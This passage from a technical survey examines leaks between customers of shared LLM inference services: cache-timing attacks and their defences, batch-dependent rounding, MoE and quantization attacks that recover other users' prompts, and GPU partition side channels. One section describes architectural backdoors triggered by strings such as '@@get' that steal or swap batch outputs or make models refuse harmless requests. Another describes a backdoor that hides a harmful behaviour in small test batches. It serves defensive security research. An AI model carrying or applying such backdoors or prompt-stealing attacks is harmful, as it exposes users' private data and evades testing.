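Timing still reveals everything the detectors judge harmless, including secrets they misclassify. On long prompts where the context mattered, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%. DeepSeek-R1 was right more than 90% of the time on such prompts, but it only receives the cases that the small model flags as uncertain. Pennas and colleagues built their own version of SafeKV, whose code is not public, and found that it missed the secrets in about 3% of prompts. The missed secrets include "I pick up insulin weekly", which names no one but reveals an illness.

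To limit such mistakes, SafeKV divides the number of different users who reuse a block by its total number of hits. Forty hits from 30 users give 0.75, while 40 hits from two users give 0.05. A ratio that stays low suggests that someone is probing the block, so SafeKV makes the block private again. In a test with five-second windows, this reduced the attacker's AUROC to about 0.5, no better than chance. The method works well against an attacker who needs hundreds of guesses, but not against one who needs a single probe, because that attacker has the answer before SafeKV makes the block private.

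*CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later defence from the PromptPeek group, makes the same kind of decision for each token. With ordinary prefix caching, one private name prevents everything after it from being shared. If a three-token name begins after the first 300 tokens of a 600-token letter, an engine with 16-token blocks can share at most 288 tokens. CachePrune can also share text after the name, wherever the same passage appears in another prompt.

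A passage's keys and values depend on what came before it, so CachePrune looks for passages that depend mostly on themselves. Let $a_{ij}$ be the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. A passage from token $l$ to token $r$ qualifies if

$$\sum_{i=l}^{r}\sum_{j=l}^{i} a_{ij} \;>\; \sum_{i=l}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{l-1} a_{ij},$$

that is, if its tokens attend more to each other than to the text before the passage. It must also be at least 128 tokens long. On reuse, the engine recomputes the 25% of its tokens that depend most on the earlier text. The result is an approximation. On two question-answering tests, the quality score fell from 0.30 to 0.28 and from 0.25 to 0.23.

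CachePrune cut the average time to first token on a set of meeting transcripts from 1,554 to 342 milliseconds, a factor of 4.5. That test favours sharing, because the cache already held a copy of each prompt with only the private words replaced. The comparison system also reused nothing, not even a user's own earlier text, so the gain over ordinary salting would probably be smaller.

In a simulation, an attacker with unlimited probes could not directly recover any of the tokens marked as sensitive. A language model guessing from the surrounding text got 2.2% of them exactly right and produced a different wording with the same meaning for 6.4%. But this protection may cover few tokens. In the prompts that Wu and colleagues analysed, a personal-data detector flagged only 2.3% of what users wrote, so most of a user's question could still be shared. A stricter mode shares only system prompts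 and outside documents, but timing can still show which document the system retrieved for a private question.

### Sharing until someone else reuses the text

CacheSolidarity, the system of Pennas and colleagues, does not try to understand the text. It records who created each block and watches for reuse by others:

1. User 1 sends a form letter with the name Alice, and the engine stores its blocks under user 1.
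2. User 2 sends the same letter with the name Bob. The engine reuses the blocks before the name and flags the last of them.
3. User 3 sends the letter with the name Alice. Reuse now stops at the flagged block, because the next one belongs to user 1.

User 1 can still reuse the whole letter. The method adds 0.007 milliseconds per request and 32 bytes per block. Compared with separate caches, it increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30%.

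Pennas and colleagues identify two cases that the defense does not cover. A secret in the first block has no earlier block to flag, and an attacker who is the first other person to send the right text still gets a full cache hit. In four collections of real prompts, at most 1.35% had a secret in the first block, and a language model guessed between 1.5% and 5.0% of the secrets on the first try. Those low figures do not apply to an attacker who already has the exact text and does not need to guess.

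Sun and Xiao tested this case and detected the first hit from another account with a one-shot advantage of 0.979 to 0.983. The flags also leaked information, because a flag left by the victim's request changes how much of a later request can be reused. Reading the flags gave an advantage of 0.973 to 0.981. These tests used corrected code because the published version did not clear flags when it reused a block for other text.

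CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection when the reply times of hits and misses are too similar to tell apart, which happens mainly on busy servers. Pennas and colleagues suggest settings that allow this for general-purpose services. The test covers only the reply to the probe, but under heavy traffic, requests queued behind a hit can still reveal it. A service that wants the protection should therefore leave it on.

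### Salting only the private part

Addagada proposes a variant of the salt that preserves a shared beginning. If the first $m$ blocks contain the same instructions for everyone, the engine hashes them without a salt and adds the tenant's salt at the next block:

$$h_m = H(\sigma_p,\ h_{m-1},\ \text{tokens}_m).$$

Every later hash depends on $h_m$, so tenants share the instructions but nothing after them. For a prompt with 2,000 shared and 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 149.6 for a new prompt and 32.8 for a fully cached one. That would preserve 93% of the benefit of unrestricted sharing, or 63% with 1,500 shared tokens. These figures are calculated from other measurements rather than from a test of the method. Current engines have no setting for where the salt should begin.

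Others can still detect that someone recently used the shared instructions. This hardly matters if thousands of customers use the same instructions, but if only one company does, a cache hit shows that the company is active. The operator must also place the boundary between shared and private text correctly, because if it comes one block too late, private text falls into the shared part.

### What these designs promise

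Few of these designs aim to hide every trace of other customers. CachePrune guarantees that timing will not directly reveal tokens marked as sensitive, but explicitly excludes what an attacker could infer from the remaining text. Chu and colleagues aim to isolate sensitive blocks and limit the damage when a detector fails. Pennas and colleagues state the conditions of their guarantee and recommend full isolation for anyone who needs absolute security.

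Such protection may be good enough for a shop's customer service, where the main worry is that names and card numbers might leak. It is a poor fit for a law firm, where even the fact that someone asked about a particular contract may be confidential. Sun and Xiao's tests apply the law firm's stricter standard, so a high attacker advantage in them does not mean that a design fails at its intended purpose.

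### Why delays do not hide a hit

Several papers on cache attacks suggest delaying a fast reply until it would have arrived without the cache. Sun and Xiao tested the best case for this defense by assuming that the hit request looks exactly like a miss. The attacker's listeners still revealed the hit, because the requests behind it started earlier.

Adding random delay to every reply also protects against eavesdroppers. In KVGov's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced the success rate of a simplified PromptPeek attack to below 1%. Cache hits in that simulation always took 5 milliseconds and misses 50. KVGov does not depend on the noise, because its salt already prevents cache hits between tenants. Sun and Xiao added the same noise to reply times from a real engine.

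| Protection | Cached text and load | One-shot advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hit request looks like a miss | Idle vLLM and SGLang | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| 20 ms noise on every reply | 1,024 tokens or more, idle | 0.986 to 0.989 |
| 20 ms noise on every reply | 256 tokens, idle | 0.67 |
| 20 ms noise on every reply | 256 tokens or more, up to half capacity | 0.987 to 1.000 |

The noise fails because a hit moves all the listeners in the same direction, while random delays partly cancel out when the attacker averages them. Let $s$ be the shift, meaning the time by which the hit speeds up each listener. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the attacker places $n$ listeners in the step before the probe and $n$ in the step after it. If the engine's own timing varies little, comparing the two averages gives an advantage of at least

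$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one listener on each side, a shift of a full 156-millisecond step and 20 milliseconds of noise, this is already 0.994. With eight on each side, the noise would have to be about eight times the shift to reduce the bound to 0.1.

Sun and Xiao also tried exponentially distributed delays, which are usually short and occasionally very long. These reduced the measured advantage to 0.1 only when the average delay was 9 to 16 times the shift, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply. To hide a saving of 69 milliseconds, a provider would have to delay replies by an average of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, so customers would get faster replies without a shared cache.

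Spacing out requests as they enter the engine makes the attack harder on a busy server. When Sun and Xiao spaced the attacker's requests 5 milliseconds apart, the attacker's advantage for a 1,024-token text fell to between 0.56 and 0.66. On an idle server, the advantage for longer texts stayed at 1.00 even with requests 30 milliseconds apart, because no other requests arrived between them.

A cache hit can also affect other customers. It frees memory, so their own cached text may stay available for longer, and it leaves the GPU idle for a moment, after which the next steps run faster. In one model that combines two kinds of attention, a request that reused nothing took 11 to 25 milliseconds longer because another account had cached the same beginning. A provider that wants to hide sharing has to deal with all these effects.

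### The limit on hidden sharing

Better engineering cannot fully solve this problem. If a customer receives faster replies because others sent the same text, the speed itself tells the customer something about those others. Sun and Xiao turn this observation into a limit. Suppose that the one-shot advantage of any attacker who stays within the provider's rate limits is at most $\varepsilon$. If $k$ other accounts have sent a text, the average benefit $G$ that a rate-limited customer gets from their having done so satisfies

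$$G \le R\,k\,\varepsilon,$$

where $R$ is the range of possible values of the benefit, such as the longest reply time before a timeout. In words, the gain is at most of order $k$ times the leakage allowed. With five other accounts, a leakage of 0.001 and reply times between zero and one second, sharing can save the customer at most 5 milliseconds on average. With zero leakage, it can save the customer nothing, and only the provider can benefit.

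The argument treats the customer who benefits from sharing as a possible observer. Suppose that five other accounts have sent a text and the customer then sends it too. Replacing the text in one of those accounts with random text of equal length can change the probability of anything the customer might observe by at most $\varepsilon$, since a larger change would let the customer detect the replacement. Replacing it in the other four accounts as well brings the total change to at most $5\varepsilon$. Nobody else has then sent the text and the customer gains nothing from sharing, so the original benefit must have been small.

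This holds regardless of how the provider uses customers' identities, provided that the accounts that sent the text do not change their behaviour in response to the content of the model's replies, and that the length of those replies is fixed. Changes in behaviour or reply length could reveal the text even without a cache. The proof also assumes that the time a step takes depends on the number and length of its requests, not their content, so it does not cover mixture-of-experts models. It is still an open question whether a provider could pass savings on to very large customers above the rate limit while hiding them from everyone else.

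The limit is also loose for very popular text. With 1,000 other accounts and a leakage of 0.001, it allows a saving of a full second, so it does not rule out useful sharing of common instructions with little leakage, though it does not show how to achieve this. Because $\varepsilon$ measures leakage at the attacker's best opportunity, such as an idle server at night, a design that leaks little on average may still have a high $\varepsilon$.

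### Running in lockstep with an unshared cache

Sun and Xiao describe a way to reach zero leakage in principle. The provider runs a replica of the scheduler alongside the real engine. The replica performs no model computation and treats every cache hit on another tenant's text as a miss. It selects the requests for each step and gives the step a fixed duration, long enough to do all the work if nothing were shared. The real engine skips the cached work but holds the results until the replica's step ends. It also bases rejections, usage records and bills on the replica.

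For example, the replica might allow 160 milliseconds for a full step that includes 1,024 tokens cached by another tenant. The real engine finishes in about 88 milliseconds and waits for the other 72, so every customer sees the timing of a service that doesn't share caches. The provider can leave the GPU idle during the wait to save energy, or use it for its own work, provided that work never delays a customer.

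The construction applies to a single model instance and needs very precise timers. It also requires that a reply never depend on the other requests in its batch, which the tested vLLM version does not guarantee. Idle time is also a problem because the GPU runs faster after a pause. In a small benchmark with fixed deadlines, the advantage was 0.98 without a safety margin and 0.55 with a 2% margin. A 5% margin hid the difference, but in a repeat experiment the advantage still ranged from 0.19 to 0.57 at margins of 3%, 5% and 7%.

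The margin adds a lot of overhead because the provider never knows exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. It has to allow for the longest plausible time in every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. Sun and Xiao prove that when prompts fill every step, schemes that only pause the engine or hold back its output cannot avoid this overhead.

The uncertainty was 0.13% to 0.77% of a full step, or 0.2 to 1.2 milliseconds, with a table of measured step times, and 8% to 16% with a less precise formula. If every step might contain a hit, these pauses use up the 68 milliseconds saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, and the roughly 300 milliseconds saved by a 4,096-token hit within 2 to 230 seconds. The scheme therefore makes sense only when hits are frequent and the provider cares more about energy than capacity. For other services, Sun and Xiao recommend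 a salt for each group of users who trust one another. They recommend that providers offer any wider sharing as an explicit option and disclose its leakage.

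## When requests computed together affect each other

Customers who share no cached text may still share a batch. In principle this is harmless. A layer of the model multiplies a matrix $X$, which has one row for each token, by a matrix of weights $W$, and row $i$ of the result is

$$(XW)_i = X_i W,$$

which involves no other row. Attention does combine tokens, but only those of the same request. Each customer should therefore get the same reply as if the request had run alone.

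The reply to a request can change depending on which other requests are in its batch. The cause is usually a harmless rounding error, but some designs let one customer spoil another's answer or work out what the other customer wrote.

### Rounding that follows the load

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. If two processor cores each add half of the list, they get 1000 and 8, which add up to 1008 and round to 1010.

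Kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, choose how to split such sums partly by the size of the batch. When there are many requests, each core can handle whole sums by itself, but when there are few, a kernel splits each sum among several cores to keep them all busy. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that these choices can change a model's replies. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

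*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang at three levels of load. The load alone changed Qwen3-30B-A3B's text on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed at about 94% at all three levels.

The choice of kernel depends on quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch and the length of the requests, not directly on their words. An observer who repeats a prompt and compares the log probabilities (the model's scores for each token) might learn something about how busy the server is. Neither of these experiments included an attempt to recover another customer's text this way. Commercial services also have other sources of variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks, and names changes of GPU between requests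 as another likely cause.

### Experts with limited room

Mixture-of-experts models allow much stronger interference. In each layer, a router scores a set of smaller networks, the experts, and sends each token to the best few. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert accepts, because one overloaded expert would hold up the rest. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

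$$B_e = \text{round}\left(\frac{kCN}{n}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $n$ the number of experts, $k$ the number of experts per token and $C$ a margin for uneven demand. With 96 tokens, 8 experts and 2 experts per token, the average expert gets 24 tokens, and a margin of 1.6 lets it accept 38. A token that finds its expert full skips it and goes on to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

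If the engine assigns places in batch order, earlier requests can push out the tokens of later ones. Hayes and colleagues added a limit of 38 tokens to the open model Mixtral-8x7B and gave it the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". They placed this victim prompt last in the batch and controlled the seven other requests. After about 60 rounds of random changes to their own text, they filled one expert. The victim's token lost its place there, and "1" became a more likely answer than "2". The attack failed with a margin of 2 or more, and it failed on the unmodified model, which sets no limit.

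Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used the same competition to read a victim's prompt. They studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. The attacker fills an expert until one place is left, then makes a guessed token compete with the victim's next token for that place. The higher-scoring token wins regardless of order in the batch, unless the two tokens are identical, in which case their scores tie and the order decides. The attacker sends the batch twice, with the order swapped, and checks whether the guess was processed differently.

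The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, with about 100 queries per character. However, the conditions favored the attacker, who had a copy of the model and could repeatedly batch the victim's message with their own queries, at a chosen position. The test also used only the first two layers of Mixtral, allowed only 27 possible characters, and rounded the router's weights to produce ties.

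Expert-choice routing has not become standard in models that generate text. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), having experts choose tokens jointly across a batch is poorly suited to generating text one token at a time. Providers can also add capacity for popular experts instead of dropping tokens. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) describes a deployment of DeepSeek-V3 that spreads 256 experts over 320 GPUs and uses the 64 spare GPUs for copies of the busiest experts.

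vLLM's developers have checked that several mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, give identical output in different batches when the engine runs in a special mode described below. Such tests would probably fail if other requests could displace a token, which suggests that vLLM drops no tokens for these models.

But some current models do drop tokens. *TuringLLM* (2026), from the carmaker Xpeng, presents a 20-billion-parameter model that limits how many tokens each expert accepts while it processes prompts. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, an expert receives 32 on average and accepts at most 40, keeping those with the highest scores. The limit is calculated from the number of tokens in one input, so customers would affect each other only if an engine applied it to several prompts together. According to *Capacity Overflow* (2026), mixture-of-experts models for images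 typically have limits that grow with the whole batch. The paper also describes how a malicious supplier could use such limits to hide a harmful behaviour. One expert suppresses the behaviour in small test batches, but in a large batch some tokens exceed that expert's limit and skip it, so the behaviour appears.

### One scale for the whole batch

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. When an engine quantizes activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token, it needs a scale that fits the largest and smallest values into the available range. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, give the usual calculation for 8 bits:

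$$\alpha = \frac{\max - \min}{255}, \qquad \beta = -\text{round}\left(\frac{\min}{\alpha}\right), \qquad x_q = \text{round}\left(\frac{x}{\alpha} + \beta\right).$$

The stored whole number is $x_q$, and the model later recovers approximately $x$ as $\alpha(x_q - \beta)$. Some software takes the maximum and minimum over the entire batch, so an unusually large value in one customer's row makes the rounding coarser for everyone. Suppose the smallest value in the batch is −1.00, customer A's row contains the value 0.23, and the largest value comes from customer B.

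| Customer B's largest value | Scale $\alpha$ | Stored number for A's 0.23 | Value the model uses for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 0.01 | 123 | 0.23 |
| 9.20 | 0.04 | 31 | 0.24 |
| 24.50 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.20 |

Foerster and colleagues turned this dependence into an attack. The attacker's request runs in a batch of two with the victim's, and at each decode step the attacker records the log probability of the most likely token in their own reply. The attacker then repeats the step on a private copy of the model, trying candidates for the victim's token, starting with the most plausible. A candidate that reproduces the log probability to within one millionth is almost certainly the victim's token.

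In completed runs, the attack recovered 99.6% to 100% of tokens. Two general-purpose models needed an average of 985 and 1,343 candidates per token on Wikipedia text, and 88 and 96 of 100 runs, respectively, finished within the four-hour limit. However, the models were tiny, with at most 135 million parameters, and the batch contained no one else's requests. An attacker could fill the remaining places in a larger batch with copies of one request, but outputs from commercial services also vary for other reasons. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt 20 times through the model marketplace OpenRouter, the log probabilities varied between replies. Nobody has yet recovered tokens this way from a commercial service.

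In April 2026, a survey by Foerster and colleagues found that batch-wide scales were the default in vLLM's online 8-bit floating-point mode and in dynamic quantization with ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, and an option in SGLang. Using a separate scale for each token eliminates the leak. It is also more accurate, and it can be faster on GPUs because the cores don't have to compare values across the batch. Providers therefore have little reason to keep batch-wide scales.

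### Models altered to mix customers' data

All the leaks described so far come from ordinary software. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can alter the model's architecture can build a far more efficient leak. A model file can contain a graph of the operations to perform as well as the weights, and many people who convert models to other formats or republish them could add a few operations to that graph.

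The added operations do nothing until a prompt begins with a trigger such as "@@get". They detect the trigger by adding up part of the first keys in the KV cache and comparing the sum with a stored number. Those keys stay in the cache, so the backdoor remains active for the whole reply. A "get" trigger copies the victim's output into the attacker's reply without changing what the victim receives. A "set" trigger sends the attacker's output to the victim instead. Both always work once triggered because they copy memory between batch entries.

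Neither gives the attacker the victim's prompt. To get it, Küchler and colleagues used a "steer" attack, which shifts the model's internal values so that it repeats the user's question before answering. They tested this on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With one wording and the best layer for each model, the models repeated the question in 88% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 8% without the backdoor. The same method could make all three models refuse harmless requests. The attacker cannot choose whose request lands in the batch, so the method is better suited to collecting any customer's data than to targeting a particular person.

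To find such backdoors before deployment, the paper proposes a program called the Batch Isolation Checker. It labels each customer in the batch with a number and tracks these labels through the graph. For each value, it records only the lowest and highest label of the data that could have influenced it. A value computed from customer 2's data and the weights has the pair (2, 2), since the weights have no label. If an operation takes the maximum over customers 1 to 3, the result has the pair (1, 3). Later operations can widen a pair but never narrow it, so any value computed from mixed data will also have two different labels. If both labels on every output match the number of the customer who receives it, the graph satisfies noninterference for the contents of replies.

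Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the ONNX community on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. It proved that 361 don't leak between batch entries and found 269 that do. In all 269, the leak came from an operation that sets a quantization scale over the whole batch, not from a deliberate backdoor. Küchler and colleagues considered this leak potentially hard to exploit, but a year later Foerster and colleagues recovered text through the same kind of scale. The checker reached neither result for the other 1,050 files. It needs fixed sizes for all data and a rule for every operation in the graph.

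Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check, and a provider has to check each version only once. But each proof covers one set of input sizes, so a backdoor that activates only at another size could go undetected. The checker also relies on the engine handling batches and the KV cache correctly, and on nobody altering the model during compilation. It would not have detected the GLM-5.3 fault at Cloudflare, which was in the engine.

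### Kernels that always add in the same order

*Batch-invariant* kernels give a request exactly the same output whatever else is in the batch. Engineers developed them mainly for reproducible tests and for training, but they also close the channel that rounding creates between requests. For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide the work the same way at every batch size, even when another way would be faster.

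Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because the work for a long conversation has to be split into pieces across several cores. Ordinary kernels often choose the number of pieces according to how many cores are free. With 1,000 cached tokens, each core adds up 250 if there are four pieces but 500 if there are two, which changes the rounding. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of a piece instead. If that size is 256, the kernel always splits the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. It must also use the same pieces whether the tokens are cached or newly computed.

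Giving up the fastest kernel for each situation makes serving slower, and the measured slowdowns vary widely. The earliest figures come from Thinking Machines Lab's version and from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *BlockLock* (2026) and Xin and colleagues later compared the engines' built-in modes with their own methods.

| Measured by | Method | Compared with the ordinary engine |
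|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Early kernels in vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 replies |
| LMSYS | SGLang's mode in 2025 | 34% slower on average |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM's mode | More than twice the latency |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang's mode in 2026 | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM's mode in 2026 | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long per output token |
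| *BlockLock* | Batches of a fixed shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.01 to 1.22 times as long per output token |

The highest ratios partly reflect queueing. Xin and colleagues tested each engine at loads up to the maximum its ordinary version could sustain. A slower version can't keep up with that load, so its queue keeps growing. Even so, a mode that doubles the time per token slows a busy server far less than running requests one at a time does.

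Detent is fast because many optimised kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. The variation comes from the engine, which picks a kernel and its settings for each batch. Detent analyses that selection code and finds the fewest values it has to hold constant, six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It then tunes those values for the expected traffic. If the traffic changes, they may suit it badly. In the worst case, replies took 4.17 times as long as with the right values. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a standard shape, so ordinary kernels always divide the work the same way.

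In late 2026, both major open-source engines offer batch invariance, but neither turns it on by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta. Operators enable it with an environment variable, and it works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. It does not yet cover certain unusual layer sizes when several GPUs share a model. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025) also lists as open work speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to check. Operators have reason to test their own setup, since *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) found that none of the small models it tested was batch-invariant when run with vLLM's first version on the study's GPUs.

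A start-up option turns on SGLang's deterministic mode. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the prefix cache works in this mode with the FlashAttention 3 and Triton attention kernels but not with FlashInfer. A request with a fixed random seed should always give the same reply in this mode, but Xin and colleagues found that the output changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

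Batch-invariant kernels also cannot fix a calculation that itself depends on the whole batch. Xin and colleagues note that 8-bit serving still needs a separate scale for each token or one fixed in advance. A limit on expert capacity would likewise have to apply to each request separately.

### Identical replies at different times

Even if the content of a server's replies never depends on the batch, their timing can still reveal other customers' activity. Requests still compete for places in a step and for memory bandwidth, and when one request's prefix is cached, the requests queued behind it can start sooner.

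Batch invariance can itself add a way for customers to affect each other. If an engine uses the slower kernels only when a request requires them, that request slows down every other request in its batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell 56% after one such request joined a batch. Other customers could notice the delay, and an attacker could cause it deliberately. The paper's system avoids this by generating tokens with fast kernels, then checking them in a fixed order only for requests that need the check.

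Scheduling can also depend on what a customer writes. Some experimental engines predict the length of each reply and serve the shortest predicted replies first. *Jumping the Line* (2026) describes an attacker who adds an ending to a prompt that makes the engine predict a short reply and move the request ahead of other people's. The attacker needs access to a model and its length predictor to construct the ending, but may then try it on a different model. Such a request can delay everyone behind it without changing their replies. *Isonomy* (2026) aims to protect every request from timing leaks during prefill at nearly the throughput of full sharing.

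### Private adapters on shared weights

Many businesses want a model trained on their own data, but a full copy for each would fill a GPU. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) stores only a small correction to the weights. For a token's vector $x$ and tenant $t$, a layer computes

$$y = xW + xA_tB_t,$$

where everyone shares $W$ and only tenant $t$ uses $A_t$ and $B_t$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, $A_t$ and $B_t$ together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as $W$.

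A request specifies its adapter, and the gateway should check that the account may use it. The engine then loads the adapter into GPU memory if necessary and records which adapter each request uses. In a batch with requests from three companies, the engine computes $xW$ for all tokens together. A special kernel uses the record to apply the right $A_t$ and $B_t$ to each company's tokens. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes servers that keep thousands of adapters available this way.

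Isolation therefore depends on one more table in the engine. A wrong entry would give a customer fluent replies from another company's private model, and the customer might never notice. The adapter also affects the attention keys and values, so the prefix cache must not reuse blocks between adapters, even when the prompts are identical. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) calls for separate encryption keys and KV caches for each tenant when adapters share a batch. Its own design avoids the problem by putting one model and one adapter in each protected virtual machine.

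No one seems to have published a measurement of one tenant's adapter leaking to another tenant through a shared batch. This is weak evidence that such leaks don't happen, because researchers have hardly looked for them. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) reviewed 62 papers on multi-adapter serving systems and found none that dealt with performance isolation between tenants or with untrusted adapters.

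Effects on speed are better documented. Engines that ignore differences in adapter rank run more slowly when they serve adapters of different ranks together, so a tenant with a large adapter can delay those with small ones. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) cites work showing that a whole server can become congested when it repeatedly loads adapters into GPU memory while the KV cache is short of space. In principle, a tenant whose first reply is unusually slow could infer that other companies' traffic had pushed its adapter out of GPU memory.

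The same paper warns about compression methods that derive a common set of components from many private adapters, because each tenant's model then contains something learned from other tenants' data. The operator of the shared model may also be able to copy an adapter that a tenant keeps on its own machine. In the service *Symbiosis* (2025) describes, the tenant applies the adapter locally and exchanges activations with the shared model. The operator can calculate the adapter's effect by comparing the activations before and after it, so *Symbiosis* lets the tenant add noise that only the tenant can remove.

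## Dividing one accelerator between customers

A provider can give each customer a separate engine and still run several engines on one accelerator. Some providers also rent out part of a GPU and let the customer run any program on it. All the attacks below require at least that level of access.

### Four ways to share a GPU

With *time slicing*, programs take turns on the whole GPU. While one program waits, its data stay in GPU memory. Suppose a turn lasts 2 milliseconds and a customer's job takes 10 milliseconds on an idle GPU. If a neighbour is also busy, the job takes about 20 milliseconds, so the customer can tell that someone else is using the GPU.

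NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (MPS) lets programs run on one GPU at the same time. Martín and colleagues explain that it merges the programs' CUDA contexts, the state that NVIDIA's driver keeps for each program on the GPU. This avoids the delay of switching between contexts. However, *Flex-MIG* (Kim, Yeom and Kim, 2025) points out that the programs still share the level-2 cache (the large on-chip cache in front of GPU memory) and the memory itself, so one program can slow down another.

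MIG's hardware partitions all run at once, and each has its own share even of the level-2 cache.

A *virtual GPU* (vGPU) belongs to a virtual machine, which has its own copy of the driver. A manager program on the host passes work from all the virtual machines to the physical GPU, where the virtual GPUs either take turns or each use a MIG partition.

| Method | Who can run at once | Arithmetic units | Level-2 cache and memory | Address translation | Driver |
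|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | One program | All of them, in turn | Shared | Own tables, shared hardware | Shared |
| MPS | Several programs | Shared | Shared | Own tables, shared hardware | Shared |
| MIG | Every partition | Separate | Separate | Own tables, partly shared hardware | Shared between containers |
| vGPU, taking turns | One virtual machine | All of them, in turn | Shared cache, fixed share of memory | Own tables, shared hardware | Own driver, shared manager |
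| vGPU on MIG | Every partition | Separate | Separate | Own tables, partly shared hardware | Own driver, shared manager |

Separate address tables stop a program from directly reading another program's memory, but it can still detect the other program's effect on any resource they share.

Martín and colleagues tested how well these methods protect a program's speed. They ran one image model at the highest rate at which it never missed a deadline, then gradually increased the load from a second program. They concluded that MIG isolates programs well on an A100. This is good evidence that MIG keeps response times predictable, but much weaker evidence that it protects secrecy, because a delay far too small to cause a missed deadline can still carry information.

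### What a partition costs

MIG partitions come in fixed sizes. An A100 with 40 GB of memory can have up to seven partitions, the smallest with 5 GB. A job that needs 25 GB and five sevenths of the arithmetic units has to take the whole GPU, because no partition size falls between 20 GB and the full 40 GB. The GPU fits only two 20 GB partitions. Llama-3.1-8B would fit in each with about 4 GB to spare, enough for the KV cache of some 30,000 tokens if the engine needed no other working memory.

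The *Flex-MIG* paper reports that resizing a GPU's partitions takes 100 to 120 seconds, and the provider first has to stop everything on that GPU. A service therefore has to set up partitions in advance and clean them between customers, instead of creating one for each request and removing it afterwards.

Partitions also can't exchange data over the fast links that normally connect GPUs. This makes MIG a poor choice for models that need several GPUs, so leaks between partitions mostly affect customers who run smaller models.

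### Earlier leaks between partitions

NVIDIA advertises complete isolation between MIG partitions. Researchers have found exceptions since at least 2023, according to *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026).

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions can leak information through address translation. A program uses virtual addresses, which the GPU converts into physical ones using tables in memory. To save time, the GPU keeps recent conversions in a small translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that MIG partitions share the last level of this buffer. An observer can fill it with their own conversions, wait, and then time their own memory accesses. A slow access means that someone else's conversion has displaced one of the observer's, which reveals activity in another partition.

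In 2024, Miao and colleagues built channels through the parts of the GPU outside its arithmetic units, such as the memory and the link to the host. In 2026, Gu and colleagues found that instructions that force memory operations to finish in order still leak some information between the separate cache shares. *MIGraine*, also from 2026, used delays in handling page faults, which occur when a program touches memory that isn't yet in place. That leak persisted even when each partition belonged to a separate virtual GPU, so giving each customer a separate driver doesn't guarantee isolation either.

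### Counters shared across partitions

PAGE404 uses a newer mechanism, found in NVIDIA's GH200. This module joins a Hopper GPU to a 72-core processor by a very fast link, which lets the GPU read the processor's main memory directly. Reading its own memory is still faster, so the module moves heavily used data to the GPU automatically:

1. A hardware counter records how often the GPU reads a certain region of main memory.
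2. At 256 reads, the GPU notifies the driver.
3. The driver copies the 64 KB page that the GPU read last into GPU memory.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues worked out that the GPU has only 256 such counters, in 8 sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory. When a program reads a new region whose set is full, the GPU reassigns one of that set's counters and discards the old count.

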